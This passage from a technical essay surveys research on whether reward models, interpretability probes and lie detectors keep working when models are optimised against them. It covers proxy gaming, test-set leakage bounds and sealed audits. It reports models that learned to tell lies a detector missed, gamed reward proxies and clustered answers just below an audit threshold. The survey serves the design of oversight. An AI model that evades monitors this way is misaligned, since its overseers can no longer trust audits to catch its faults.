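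A formula for comparisons suggests that more labels would help only slowly, although it does not apply directly to labelled transcripts. Increasing a probe's training set from 1,000 transcripts to a million would add at most about 10 bits to the budget, and errors that the labels never expose could keep the real budget much lower.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of data differently, as the share of a proxy's gain that the gold score did not match. When they selected the best of 64 answers, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

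The design of the proxy can matter even when the data stay the same. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models trained on the same 40,000 examples, using best-of-n with up to 405 answers. The standard model gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores of the three, but the gold model rated them lowest. A model that combined the standard and Bayesian methods chose the answers with the highest gold scores.

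Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh data during optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining k times at equal intervals of d changes the reinforcement learning curve to d(α − β ln d + β ln k). The peak then moves to k times the original d, or k² times the KL divergence. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up, and it can hold only for a limited number of rounds. Applying it to an audit would also require fresh labels that are correct about the changed model.

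### Whether KL compares across methods

Gao and colleagues got clean curves using KL divergence within any one method, but it did not work for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same harm. They concluded that KL divergence should not serve as a common measure of optimization.

Much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning may be unrelated to the reward. For example, if a model writes "do not" and "don't" equally often before training and always writes "don't" afterward, a text with 100 such choices adds 100 bits of divergence without any change in content. Best-of-n causes little incidental divergence because it only chooses among answers the original model wrote.

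In later experiments by Wang and colleagues, best-of-n with 256 answers reached at most 4.5 nats, while reinforcement learning went past 60. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score had stopped rising but had not collapsed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty on KL divergence.

The two methods also exploited different weaknesses. With one proxy and one language model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain under reinforcement learning but none of it under best-of-n. Another proxy rewarded answers that looked diligent. Two models trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Two methods with the same KL divergence therefore may not test the same weaknesses in an audit.

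Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, extends the comparison to changes in a model's instructions. One edited prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at finding defects. Limiting the length of such edits would not reliably limit the change in behaviour, because one line can change it greatly. Wahi also shows that even applying the same KL divergence limit to every method would not rank the methods by risk, because the risk depends on whether a method can reach the evaluator's errors.

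Gao and colleagues' KL divergence compares distributions of answers to a prompt, while choosing among retrained models selects from a distribution of models, so the two measures can't be meaningfully added. A developer who keeps the best of five models applies 2.3 selection bits, even if reinforcement learning has moved each model 60 nats from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues suggest comparing methods by how much each raises the proxy score. On that scale, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. This comparison could work for a probe with a wide range of scores, but it is less useful for a pass-or-fail audit, because further optimization cannot raise the score once every answer passes.

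All of these curves may also fail for more capable models. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves could break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they did not expect their own models to do. Wang and colleagues looked for an early form of avoidance. During training, they checked an answer against the gold score whenever one proxy rated it much higher than another did, and penalised any reward that the gold score did not support. A slight cluster of answers then appeared just below the threshold for a check, with an excess of 3.7%, compared with 0.1% when the checks were random. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the clustering could be chance.

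## Whether a more detailed signal withstands more selection or leaks more

Each time developers audit a retrained model, they learn something about both the audit and the model. Information about the audit leaks when it reaches the people or the training process that will produce the next model. A more detailed audit can be harder to pass by luck, but each report can also leak more.

Suppose a misaligned model shows its fault on half of the prompts in a large pool. Auditors test it on ten prompts drawn at random and pass it only if it shows the fault on none of them. The false-pass rate is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 2 for a one-prompt audit, so the ten-prompt audit can withstand about 10 bits of selection instead of 1.

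Suppose the model fails on five of the ten prompts, and the auditors tell the developer which five. If the developer trains the fault away only on those five prompts, the next model passes, although it still shows the fault on almost half of the pool. A developer who learns only that the model failed cannot do this. But the list also has a legitimate use, because the five prompts may share a feature that points to the cause of the fault.

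### Reusing a test set

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they reuse a holdout, a set of test data kept out of training. A holdout gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy if nobody used it to choose the model, but the estimate tends to be too high if earlier results on the holdout influenced the choice. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem. Its main lesson, according to Smith (2017) in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, is that limiting the information that earlier stages of an analysis reveal also limits the bias in later stages.

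*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that makes the bias grow quickly. Entrants in a machine learning competition submit predicted labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote on each item. The kept sets are slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's items, and voting combines these advantages.

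By a rough calculation, an attacker who combines 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 items by vote gets a final entry that scores about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on new data. A single random submission's score has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the final entry scores about 14 standard deviations too high. The best of the 1,000 random submissions would score only 3.2 standard deviations too high. The vote does better because it uses all the scores, not just the highest.

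Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the previous best again. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the published score can change only about ten times. By Blum and Hardt's count, all the feedback from 1,000 submissions can then be recorded in about 180 bits. Publishing all 1,000 scores to the nearest 0.1 could take about 3,500 bits.

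*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout. Analysts work freely with the training data and send each finding to an algorithm that checks it against the holdout. If the training and holdout results agree to within a small margin, such as 0.01, the algorithm returns the training result, which only confirms what the analysts already had. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of disagreements, it stops answering. The number of findings it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

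### Counting possible histories

Both defences keep the number of possible feedback histories small. Dwork and colleagues prove that if there are at most 2ᵏ such histories, the chance of a bad outcome is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be without feedback.

Suppose the developer in the ten-prompt audit hears only verdicts and stops at the first pass. Every earlier verdict is then a failure, and the first pass can come at any of 32 points in 32 rounds, which is 5 bits. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 32 in 1,024, or about 3%, however the developer responds to the failures. This assumes that every candidate still shows the fault on half of the pool and that the developer has no other information about which prompts the auditors drew.

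A full report on the same prompts could be any of 1,024 lists of failures, so it leaks up to 10 bits. Multiplying 1 in 1,024 by 2¹⁰ gives a probability of 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything after a single report. The bound is accurate here, since the developer can pass on the second attempt.

Mostly predictable verdicts leak much less than one bit each. A series of 100 pass-or-fail results with at most three failures has about 167,000 possible patterns, so it can leak at most about 17 bits instead of 100.

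*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and the competition platform Kaggle that found less overfitting from test-set reuse than worst-case theory predicts. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition with the Ladder and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that analysts who respond only to clear improvements are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

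Another possible explanation is that successful methods are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had an AI agent search for good models using a validation set. They tested whether a fresh agent could match the result from the training data and a very short prompt, which can hold little information about the validation set. When they induced overfitting, short prompts no longer reproduced the results. The findings support this explanation in ordinary model development, but a hidden fault might also have a short description.

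### From leaked bits to bias

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the average bias. Let σ be the noise level, roughly how much a score varies when auditors repeat the same audit on new samples. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the noisy scores and the choice of which result to report. Then the average bias is at most

σ √(2I).

The errors must have light tails, a condition that any score with a fixed range meets.

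Suppose a developer receives eight pass-or-fail verdicts before choosing a model. The verdicts leak at most 8 bits, or 5.5 nats, so the bias is at most 3.3 noise units. If the developer instead receives one 730-bit feature inventory, about the length worked out earlier for a single token, the bound on the bias is 32 noise units.

The second bound is usually uninformative. If the score is a share of 100 prompts, one noise unit is at most 0.05. Eight verdicts could inflate the score by up to 0.17, but the bound for the inventory is 1.6, which exceeds the score's whole range. This does not show that the inventory causes any bias. With 10,000 prompts, the noise unit shrinks to 0.005 and the bound to 0.16, so auditors with more data can publish more detailed reports while keeping the bound low.

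The bias also depends on how the developer uses the report. If a developer reads eight long inventories and picks one of eight models, the choice contains at most 3 bits of information, so the bias is at most 2.0 units. With Gaussian noise, the bias would be 1.4. The 3-bit limit no longer applies if the developer uses the inventories to decide how to retrain, because there are far more than eight ways to do that.

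Only information about the noise counts as leakage. Russo and Zou define the signal as whatever would reappear in new data. In one of their simulations, an analyst picks the highest of 1,000 results, one of which has a higher true average. As that advantage grows, the bias shrinks, because the noise has less effect on the analyst's choice. By the same reasoning, a long report that correctly describes a fault may leak very little.

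Mutual information measures the average leak, so limiting it gives only weak protection against events that ought to be very unlikely, as Dwork and colleagues point out. With 1 bit of mutual information, the chance of a false pass can rise from one in a million to about 2.5%, because feedback that usually reveals nothing may occasionally reveal everything. If the feedback can take only two forms, the chance at most doubles, to two in a million. A hard limit on what auditors may report is therefore safer than an estimate of the average leak.

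### Blind spots

All these bounds concern sampling noise, the difference between an audit's result and the average result of the same audit on new samples. If the audit has a blind spot, that average is wrong too. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught only 2% of the false denials that a model made to free-tier users, and more prompts of the same kind would not have helped. If a developer comes across a training method that moves a fault into such a blind spot, the audit will come back clean on any number of new samples. A few verdicts may be enough to find such a method.

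Auditors can turn some blind spots into noise by drawing new labelled examples and refitting the probe each time. A kind of deception that was missing from one set of examples by chance may appear in the next, but redrawing doesn't help with faults that nobody thinks to include.

### More criteria, more winners

The Ladder leaks little because a new submission rarely sets a record on a single score. When a benchmark has several criteria, many more submissions can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards whose users can weight the criteria however they like.

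For a fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But it grows exponentially as criteria are added. Once the number of criteria is proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions, the data needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions require ten times as much data. Naming the best model without giving its score doesn't avoid the problem in the worst case, because the winners' identities can leak just as much information.

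Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a router that used a random rule to send each question to one of two models. After 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, depending on the benchmark, they combined the promising rules by majority vote into a final router. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused test data but not on held-out data.

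| Feedback to the attacker | False winners, average of four benchmarks | False winners on HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 48.5% | 0.8% |
| Task-by-task results of routers that no earlier submission dominates | 95.2% | 99.2% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out data. The detailed feedback did more harm on all four benchmarks, though how much more varied greatly. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would run into the same problem. Requiring each published result to beat the last by a clear margin produced fewer false winners, but large margins also hid real progress.

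An audit that reports on 20 suspect features is like a benchmark with 20 criteria, especially if developers can decide afterwards which features matter most. That gives them many ways to call a model the best.

### The password counterexample

A budget would be simple to manage if each leaked bit could do at most one bit of harm. John Wentworth once conjectured a similar limit on optimisation in general, that a system observing n extra bits about its environment can apply at most n extra bits of optimisation. Optimisation here means control over an outcome, measured by how many bits someone could learn about the system's goal from the outcome.

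The conjecture holds in simple cases. Suppose a light comes on only if the position of a switch differs from the result of a hidden coin toss. Seeing the coin raises a person's control over the light from zero bits to one.

A counterexample to the conjecture is a channel that can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and so conveys about a billionth of a bit on average, while a sender who knows it conveys a million bits. Observing the 50 bits of the password therefore lets the sender convey about a million more bits.

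An audit that decides whether a developer may release a model works like a lock, even if, as some readers objected, most of the world doesn't. Suppose auditors read a circuit-level account of 10,000 bits, but their verdict depends only on a few features that take 50 bits to specify. If those 50 bits leak to the training process, it may be able to pass every time and remain free to change everything else about the model, even though subtracting the leak from the total suggests that 9,950 bits of protection remain.

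Dwork and colleagues' result lets us subtract leaked bits from the false-pass budget, but not from the length of the report. If every misaligned candidate has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of passing a randomly drawn audit, a 10-bit leak leaves a budget of at least 40 bits, and a 50-bit leak may leave nothing. The subtraction fails for an audit with a fixed blind spot, because some misaligned candidates are then certain to pass. The result limits only the chance of a false pass, not the damage a model could do afterwards.

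Such leaks can happen without an attacker. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) finds that frontier language models exploited an evaluation pipeline while searching for better programs, although nobody had framed the task as an attack. The paper compares this to the exposure of questions in computerised exams. Once the system being optimised can identify a probe, the probe no longer measures what its designers intended.

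### Sealed audits

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, June 2026) analyses an AI agent whose reward comes from the audit itself. The audit is sealed, meaning its examples come from a fixed distribution that the agent cannot influence. The agent also cannot inspect the examples, and learns about them only from scores released under a set rule. Its reward after each update is the fall in its loss on the audit, which is negative if the loss rises.

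Because each step begins where the previous one ended, the intermediate losses cancel, and the total reward equals the first loss minus the final loss, however many updates there were. The agent can therefore keep earning reward only by lowering its loss on the audit's distribution.

Real audits use a finite number of examples, n, so the total reward can exceed the true improvement by up to 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true loss for any model the agent could reach. Suppose the agent can reach N models, fixed independently of the examples, and losses lie between 0 and 1. With 95% probability, Δ is at most √(ln(40N)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples, the possible excess is about 0.05 for 1,000 models and 0.37 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models. If the agent can reach models that have memorised the examples, Δ is large and the 2Δ limit is too loose to be useful.

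Mittal and Gupta's experiments used grid puzzles, not interpretability audits. In one, an attacker received 8,000 scores based on only 200 examples. The table shows how far apparent progress exceeded true progress. The permitted excess, 2Δ, was 1.64.

| How the scores were released | Excess progress |
|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same examples | 3.24 |
| Scores on a fresh subsample each time | 1.37 |
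| Ladder, rounded scores or a single release | 0.00 |

Exact scores let the attacker exceed the limit in all 20 runs. With at least 3,200 examples, the same attack never exceeded it. Fresh subsampling kept the attacker within the limit but still allowed 42% as much excess as exact scores did, so meeting the limit is a fairly weak test.

Two other experiments show why the assumptions matter. When the reward counted improvements but ignored setbacks, an agent cycling between two states accumulated a reward of 1.42 while its true performance fell slightly. Training a model directly on 24 audit examples lowered its loss on them by 2.39 but raised its loss on new examples by 1.50.

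Mittal and Gupta say that the guarantee does not show that an audit covers everything a developer cares about, or that an agent is safe. This is a serious limit for an interpretability audit. If the loss came from a fixed probe, the total reward would correctly measure how much the probe's readings had improved, even if training had only hidden the fault from the probe.

### Verdicts, fresh data and unused audits

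Auditors can reduce leakage by releasing only the verdict, drawing new data for each round, or keeping one audit unused until the end. The table shows these practices applied to the ten-prompt audit over ten rounds, again assuming every candidate shows the fault on half of the pool.

| Practice | What the developer learns | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, full reports | Which prompts failed | Up to 100% |
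| Same prompts, verdicts only | Pass or fail | At most 1% |
| New prompts each round, full reports | Which prompts failed | About 1% |
| One audit, unused until the end | Nothing before the end | 0.1% |

If the fault never appears on any prompt in the pool, the chance is 100% in every row.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested verdict-only feedback in an automated loop. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. The model received feedback from a separate development set, but all it learned from the evaluation set was which change, if any, the evaluator had accepted. The paper's method, REUSE, divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible histories of decisions.

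In 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, accepting the change with the best score led to 75 false promotions, meaning accepted changes that brought no real improvement. That was about one in five. REUSE made none, and its final programs were about as good, with an average gain of 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04. A standard correction for multiple tests also made none, but it accepted so few changes that the gain was only 2.35 points.

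This reliability makes small improvements harder to detect in later rounds. Suppose the error allowance is 5% and the old and new programs give different results on 10% of 2,000 examples. Sun and colleagues' formula then puts the smallest improvement that the method reliably detects at 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.3 points by round 200, after three accepted changes.

A bare verdict also doesn't help developers fix a fault. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the development set supplied the missing detail. Developers of language models could likewise run two audits, one whose full reports they read and one that returns only verdicts. Anthropic does something similar when it keeps its audits separate from the small evaluations on which staff test fixes.

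Drawing new data for each round lets developers read full reports, because fixing a model's behaviour on last round's prompts does little to help it pass on the next ones. The chance of passing by luck still grows with the number of attempts, and every round needs more data. If each audit needs 2,000 labelled transcripts, 50 rounds need 100,000. Models with known faults are harder to replace than prompts. Confirming a false-pass rate of 1 in 32 takes about 95 of them, so using a new set each time would take about 950 over ten rounds. Full reports also leak facts about the audit tool, such as which features it reads, and these stay the same when the prompts change.

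An audit that nobody has used yet gives the cleanest evidence. Russo and Zou's bound is then zero, because none of the developer's choices can depend on the audit's noise. But if the model fails, the developer has already paid for the whole training run and cannot tell from the verdict alone what went wrong. If the developer changes something and runs the audit again, the audit starts to become part of the search. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) gives the same warning about holdouts in general and calls them a guardrail, not a full cure.

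If only the verdict leaked, using the ten-prompt audit a second time raises the chance of a false pass only from 1 in 1,024 to at most 2 in 1,024. If the auditors explain the failure so that the developer can fix it, they need new prompts for the next final audit, and perhaps a new tool. The final audit should also be a different kind from those used during development, because similar tools may miss the same problems.

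## What happened to interpretability signals under selection and training

To find out whether a signal survives pressure, experimenters have to measure how often the model still shows the fault afterwards, according to a separate judge, and how well the signal still separates faulty outputs from sound ones. Nearly all the tests so far concern probes on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they apply the pressure within a single training run or to a choice among answers. None of them repeatedly retrained a whole model until it passed an audit, so they provide only indirect evidence about that process.

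### Probes that nobody selected on

Ordinary training can make a probe unreliable even when the model isn't trained against it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on several open-weight models, updated the models in routine ways and ran the old probes again. Most probes still worked after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Fine-tuning often made them unreliable. It affected probes for private information most, while probes for whether a model refuses or complies held up fairly well. A drop in accuracy after training against a probe therefore shows that training against it did harm only if the drop is larger than after similar training without the probe.

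Wehner and Fritz (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, using Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training. They fit each linear probe to 500 of the model's replies to toxic online comments, with labels from an outside text classifier. The model then wrote five replies to each of 10,000 further comments. For each comment, they marked the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. Picking the lowest of five is 2.3 bits of selection per comment. They then trained the model on about 7,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

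A second model had the same training, except that the outside classifier picked the replies. A third used the average of ten probes to pick them. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

| What picked the replies | Toxic replies afterwards | AUROC of older probes not used in training | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside classifier | 11% | 87% | 77% |
| One probe | 14% | 94% | 93% |
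| Ten probes | 15% | 99% | 99% |

The only probe under direct optimization pressure still had an AUROC of 98%. On the budget view, its performance should have dropped the most, and probe performance should not have dropped at all when the classifier was used for selection. The result fits better with the view that the link between a probe's reading and the model's behaviour matters most, since on that view a reading can drift while developers train for something else.

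This evidence is weak, however. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once. If they computed AUROC on the same 100 test comments as the toxicity rate, the sample for the classifier-trained model included only 11 toxic replies. Its AUROC of 77% would then have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the gap to 93% would be less than two standard errors. The classifier also supplied the test labels. After a model has been trained against that classifier, the replies the classifier still labels toxic may be borderline cases that are hard for any probe to classify.

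Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe makes the model more likely to keep the features the probe reads. But in all three conditions the model trained only on pairs of texts, so it is unclear why the probe's choices would have this effect and the classifier's would not.

A 2026 forum report describes two probes, for hallucination and weak reasoning, that were no better than chance after 200 steps of preference training on Qwen3.6-27B. This is weak evidence that training damaged them, because their AUROC was already about 50% and 34% beforehand. A fresh probe went from 47% to 53%, which the report presents as learning in a direction that the old probes missed. But both figures are so close to 50% that the activations may have carried almost no usable information about the labels at any point.

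### Choosing answers with a probe

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, used one probe both to choose answers and to train a model. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved puzzles that required combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. The probe read one layer at the end of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 98% on new puzzles.

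The probe worked well for selecting answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, which is 4 bits of selection, raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. A larger version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8.6 points.

Selection on internal signals can go further than this and still help. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B-IT generated up to 256 attempts to repair a doubtful factual claim in its own writing. Probes scored each attempt on whether it properly retracted or corrected the claim. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used web search to judge the chosen attempt. The share of successful repairs was still rising at 256 attempts, or 8 selection bits. At that point it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated the attempts itself, in writing, from 1 to 10.

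These gains resemble the Gaussian case, in which harder selection keeps producing better candidates, and fit MacDermott's view that discarding candidates is fairly safe. But choosing among answers does not change the model, so it cannot damage the probe. Retrained models differ internally, so a probe that ranks one model's answers well may be much worse at ranking models.

### The same score as a reward

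Yeung and Ramaswamy next ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the probe's score as the only reward. The table shows the run that started from the model used in the selection test.

| Training step | Average probe score | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 57% |
| 20 | 56% | 58% |
| 40 | 69% | 53% |
| 60 | 95% | 39% |
| 99 | 99% | 32% |

For the first 20 steps, the pressure did no harm and brought almost no benefit. Later, the score approached its maximum while accuracy fell by 25 points. A second run started from an earlier version of the model, whose answers were not in the probe's training data. Its score also reached 99%, and the accuracy of its first answers on new puzzles fell from 29% to 7%.

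The probe had learned to associate correctness with a style of writing. After the second run, every answer contained at least three stock markers of careful reasoning, compared with 15% of answers from the model in the selection test. The correlation between these markers and correctness was 0.32 in that model and 0.03 after the second run.

The contrast between choosing and rewarding is the clearest support so far for MacDermott's view, because both used the same probe. It does not settle the matter, since the amount of pressure also differed. Choosing applied 4 bits. If each training step used 128 answers, as in the project's ordinary runs, the reward scored 12,800 answers. At one bit per answer, even a pass-or-fail reward could then apply up to 12,800 bits.

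The view that the tie matters most can also explain the failure. On this view, training should detach a reading that plays little part in producing correct answers. Before the failure, Yeung and Ramaswamy had added the probe's direction to the model's activations and found that accuracy changed no more than it did with a random direction. After the first reward run, the probe's direction raised accuracy 8 points more than a random one at one of three strengths, which Yeung and Ramaswamy take as a sign that training had made it causal. With about 100 test cases, 8 points is only 1.4 standard errors, so the difference could easily be chance.

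They also tried two milder uses of the probe in training. In one, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the program's verdict. In the other, the program alone set the reward, but the model learned only from the four answers out of eight that the probe scored highest. Neither run collapsed. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% and 59.8% respectively, against 58.3% for training without the probe, and neither gain was statistically significant in the more cautious analysis. In both cases the program's exact check limited the effect of a misleading score, but auditors looking for a hidden goal have no such check.

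### A reward that held up

Goodfire offers Prasad and colleagues' hallucination experiment as its main evidence, and that reinforcement learning run went much better. Gemma-3-12B-IT was rewarded over 360 steps for retracting or correcting doubtful claims. The reward depended on probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, and on whether the original model judged each repair to be readable and on topic.

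Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 58% fewer hallucinated claims after training, but much of that reduction came from using the probes while the model was writing. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting repairs into the text, which reduced hallucinations in what the model wrote next, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. These figures involve choosing the best of 32 repairs. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per response, down from 63.6, so the 10% did not come from saying less.

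Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked by using them to choose among the trained model's repairs. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes were applied to the original model's activations or the trained model's. Since the reward had put direct optimization pressure on these probes, this is good evidence that they could still rank repairs.

The evidence has two limits. First, Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final judgements, so a mistake shared by both would not show up. Second, the reward did not act directly on the separate probes that detect hallucinations. On the trained model's text, those probes caught 56% to 61% of hallucinated claims at the chosen threshold. They missed the other 39% to 44%, which gives a false-pass budget of only 1.2 to 1.4 bits per claim.

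Several differences could explain why this run succeeded and the puzzle runs failed. Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran the probe on a separate copy, but they replaced that copy with the latest version of the model each round, so changes in the model's activations could raise the score. The probe score was also their entire reward. The tasks differed too, since a small model that can't solve a puzzle has no honest way to earn a high score. This contrast fits the view that the tie matters most, but without a comparison run that used an unfrozen copy, it is unclear how much the freezing contributed. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that further optimization might lead the model to evade the probe.

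### Detector accuracy and the KL penalty

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) varied signal quality and training method within one experiment. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. The lie detector was a linear probe on the model's middle layer. The labelling scheme gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 to a truthful reply, and −1 to a lie it caught, so the best possible strategy was still to lie without being caught.

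One group of models trained with DPO on the fixed pairs of replies. Another trained for 150,000 episodes with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own replies. GPT-4o judged whether the final replies were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The original model lied in 22% of cases.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | False-pass budget in bits | Replies that were lies after training |
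|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 4.3 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 1.2 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 2.5 | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly as the detector got worse. The models lied in the vast majority of replies when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. With DPO, lying rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

Detectors with larger budgets did better, as the budget view predicts. But its arithmetic fails here, since 150,000 episodes could apply far more than 4.3 bits of selection and the model still stayed mostly honest. This is probably because undetected lies were rare in the labelled data when the detector was good, so the reward model had few examples of them to learn from.

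The low end shows how much a model could learn in training when there were more examples. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2 − 3t points on average. Truthful replies earn 1, so indiscriminate lying earns more only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 57%, it would earn 0.29. The GRPO model nevertheless lied 93% of the time, so it must have learned which lies would escape detection. DPO models had the same labels but never tried their own replies, which left them less able to find those lies. This supports MacDermott's emphasis on method, although DPO, unlike resampling, still changes the weights.

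A lie detector used in training may give less protection as the learner improves. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more direct information about which lies the detector had missed, GRPO produced honest models only if the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, up from about 60%.

The strength of the KL divergence penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength mattered much less. The penalty worked by keeping the model close to its starting point, which was mostly honest. If a model already has a hidden fault when training begins, the same penalty could preserve that fault.

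Even the failed detector was still somewhat useful. Most lies from the model in the second row scored below the threshold used in training, but many of them still scored well above truthful replies. Auditors could have caught these by lowering the threshold, though this would also have caused more false alarms.

### Gradients through the probe

Letting gradients pass through a probe puts the most direct pressure on it. Wehner and Fritz tried this while training Gemma-3-1B to imitate toxic comments. Imitation training without a penalty raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while adding a penalty on the probe's score limited it to 35%. With the penalty, the probes used in training had an AUROC of 94% to 96%, compared with 97% without it. Fresh probes reached 96% to 97%, so refitting recovered nearly all of the small loss. In their preference experiment, however, fresh probes did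 no better than older probes that training had not used.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a stronger test, in which only the probe rewarded better behaviour. One pair of models, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals, was trained for 50 steps of 16 answers each, with a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. The probes were meant to detect harmful content. A separate judge scored from 0 to 1 how useful the answers would be to someone with a harmful purpose.

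When the probes stayed fixed, training reduced the penalty to zero while the harmfulness score remained above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together across the probe's threshold, so harmful text now scored as clean, and a clean reading at the old threshold was no longer evidence that the text was harmless. Fresh linear probes could still easily tell the two kinds of text apart, with an AUROC of 88% to 90%, about the same as before training.

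The results were very different when the experimenters updated the probes after every step. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the linear probe's direction rotated by up to 90 degrees over the run. A parallel test trained Qwen3-14B for 30 steps with dishonesty probes on 16 layers. The independent check was MASK, a benchmark of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The model's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with 16 probes per layer.

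Those scores appear to come from the best of up to 30 checkpoints on 100 prompts. Selecting the best of 30 equally good models with independent errors would inflate the score by about 0.09. Neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike than such models, so most of the gain is probably real.

The drop in harmfulness is harder to interpret. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers. The models often interpreted a harmful request as harmless, for example by giving a recipe for a "bomb dish", or produced broken text, especially Mistral. Removing the internal directions for refusal raised the harmfulness score of ordinary Llama 3 from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of these models by no more than 0.07. That suggests a lasting change, but removing refusal would also have little effect on models that hardly ever refuse. The honesty runs did not have this problem, and their answers stayed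 coherent.

New linear probes still worked on the models after 30 to 50 rounds of refitting. Their AUROC was 85% to 90% for harmfulness, compared with 88% to 89% before training, and 98% to 99% for dishonesty, compared with 99% before training. The view that the tie matters most explains this result better than the budget view, which would predict faster damage from refitting because each round applies new pressure. Models could easily cross a fixed threshold without changing their behaviour, but refitting stopped this from working.

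These fresh probes were mostly run on text from fixed datasets or from the original models. The tests therefore show that the trained models still represent harm and dishonesty in text they are given, but are weaker evidence of whether a probe would catch new faults in the models' own answers. On data from MASK, a fresh probe's AUROC was only 73% before training and 69% to 72% after. The runs were also short, at 480 to 800 answers each.

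### Training against one method and testing the others

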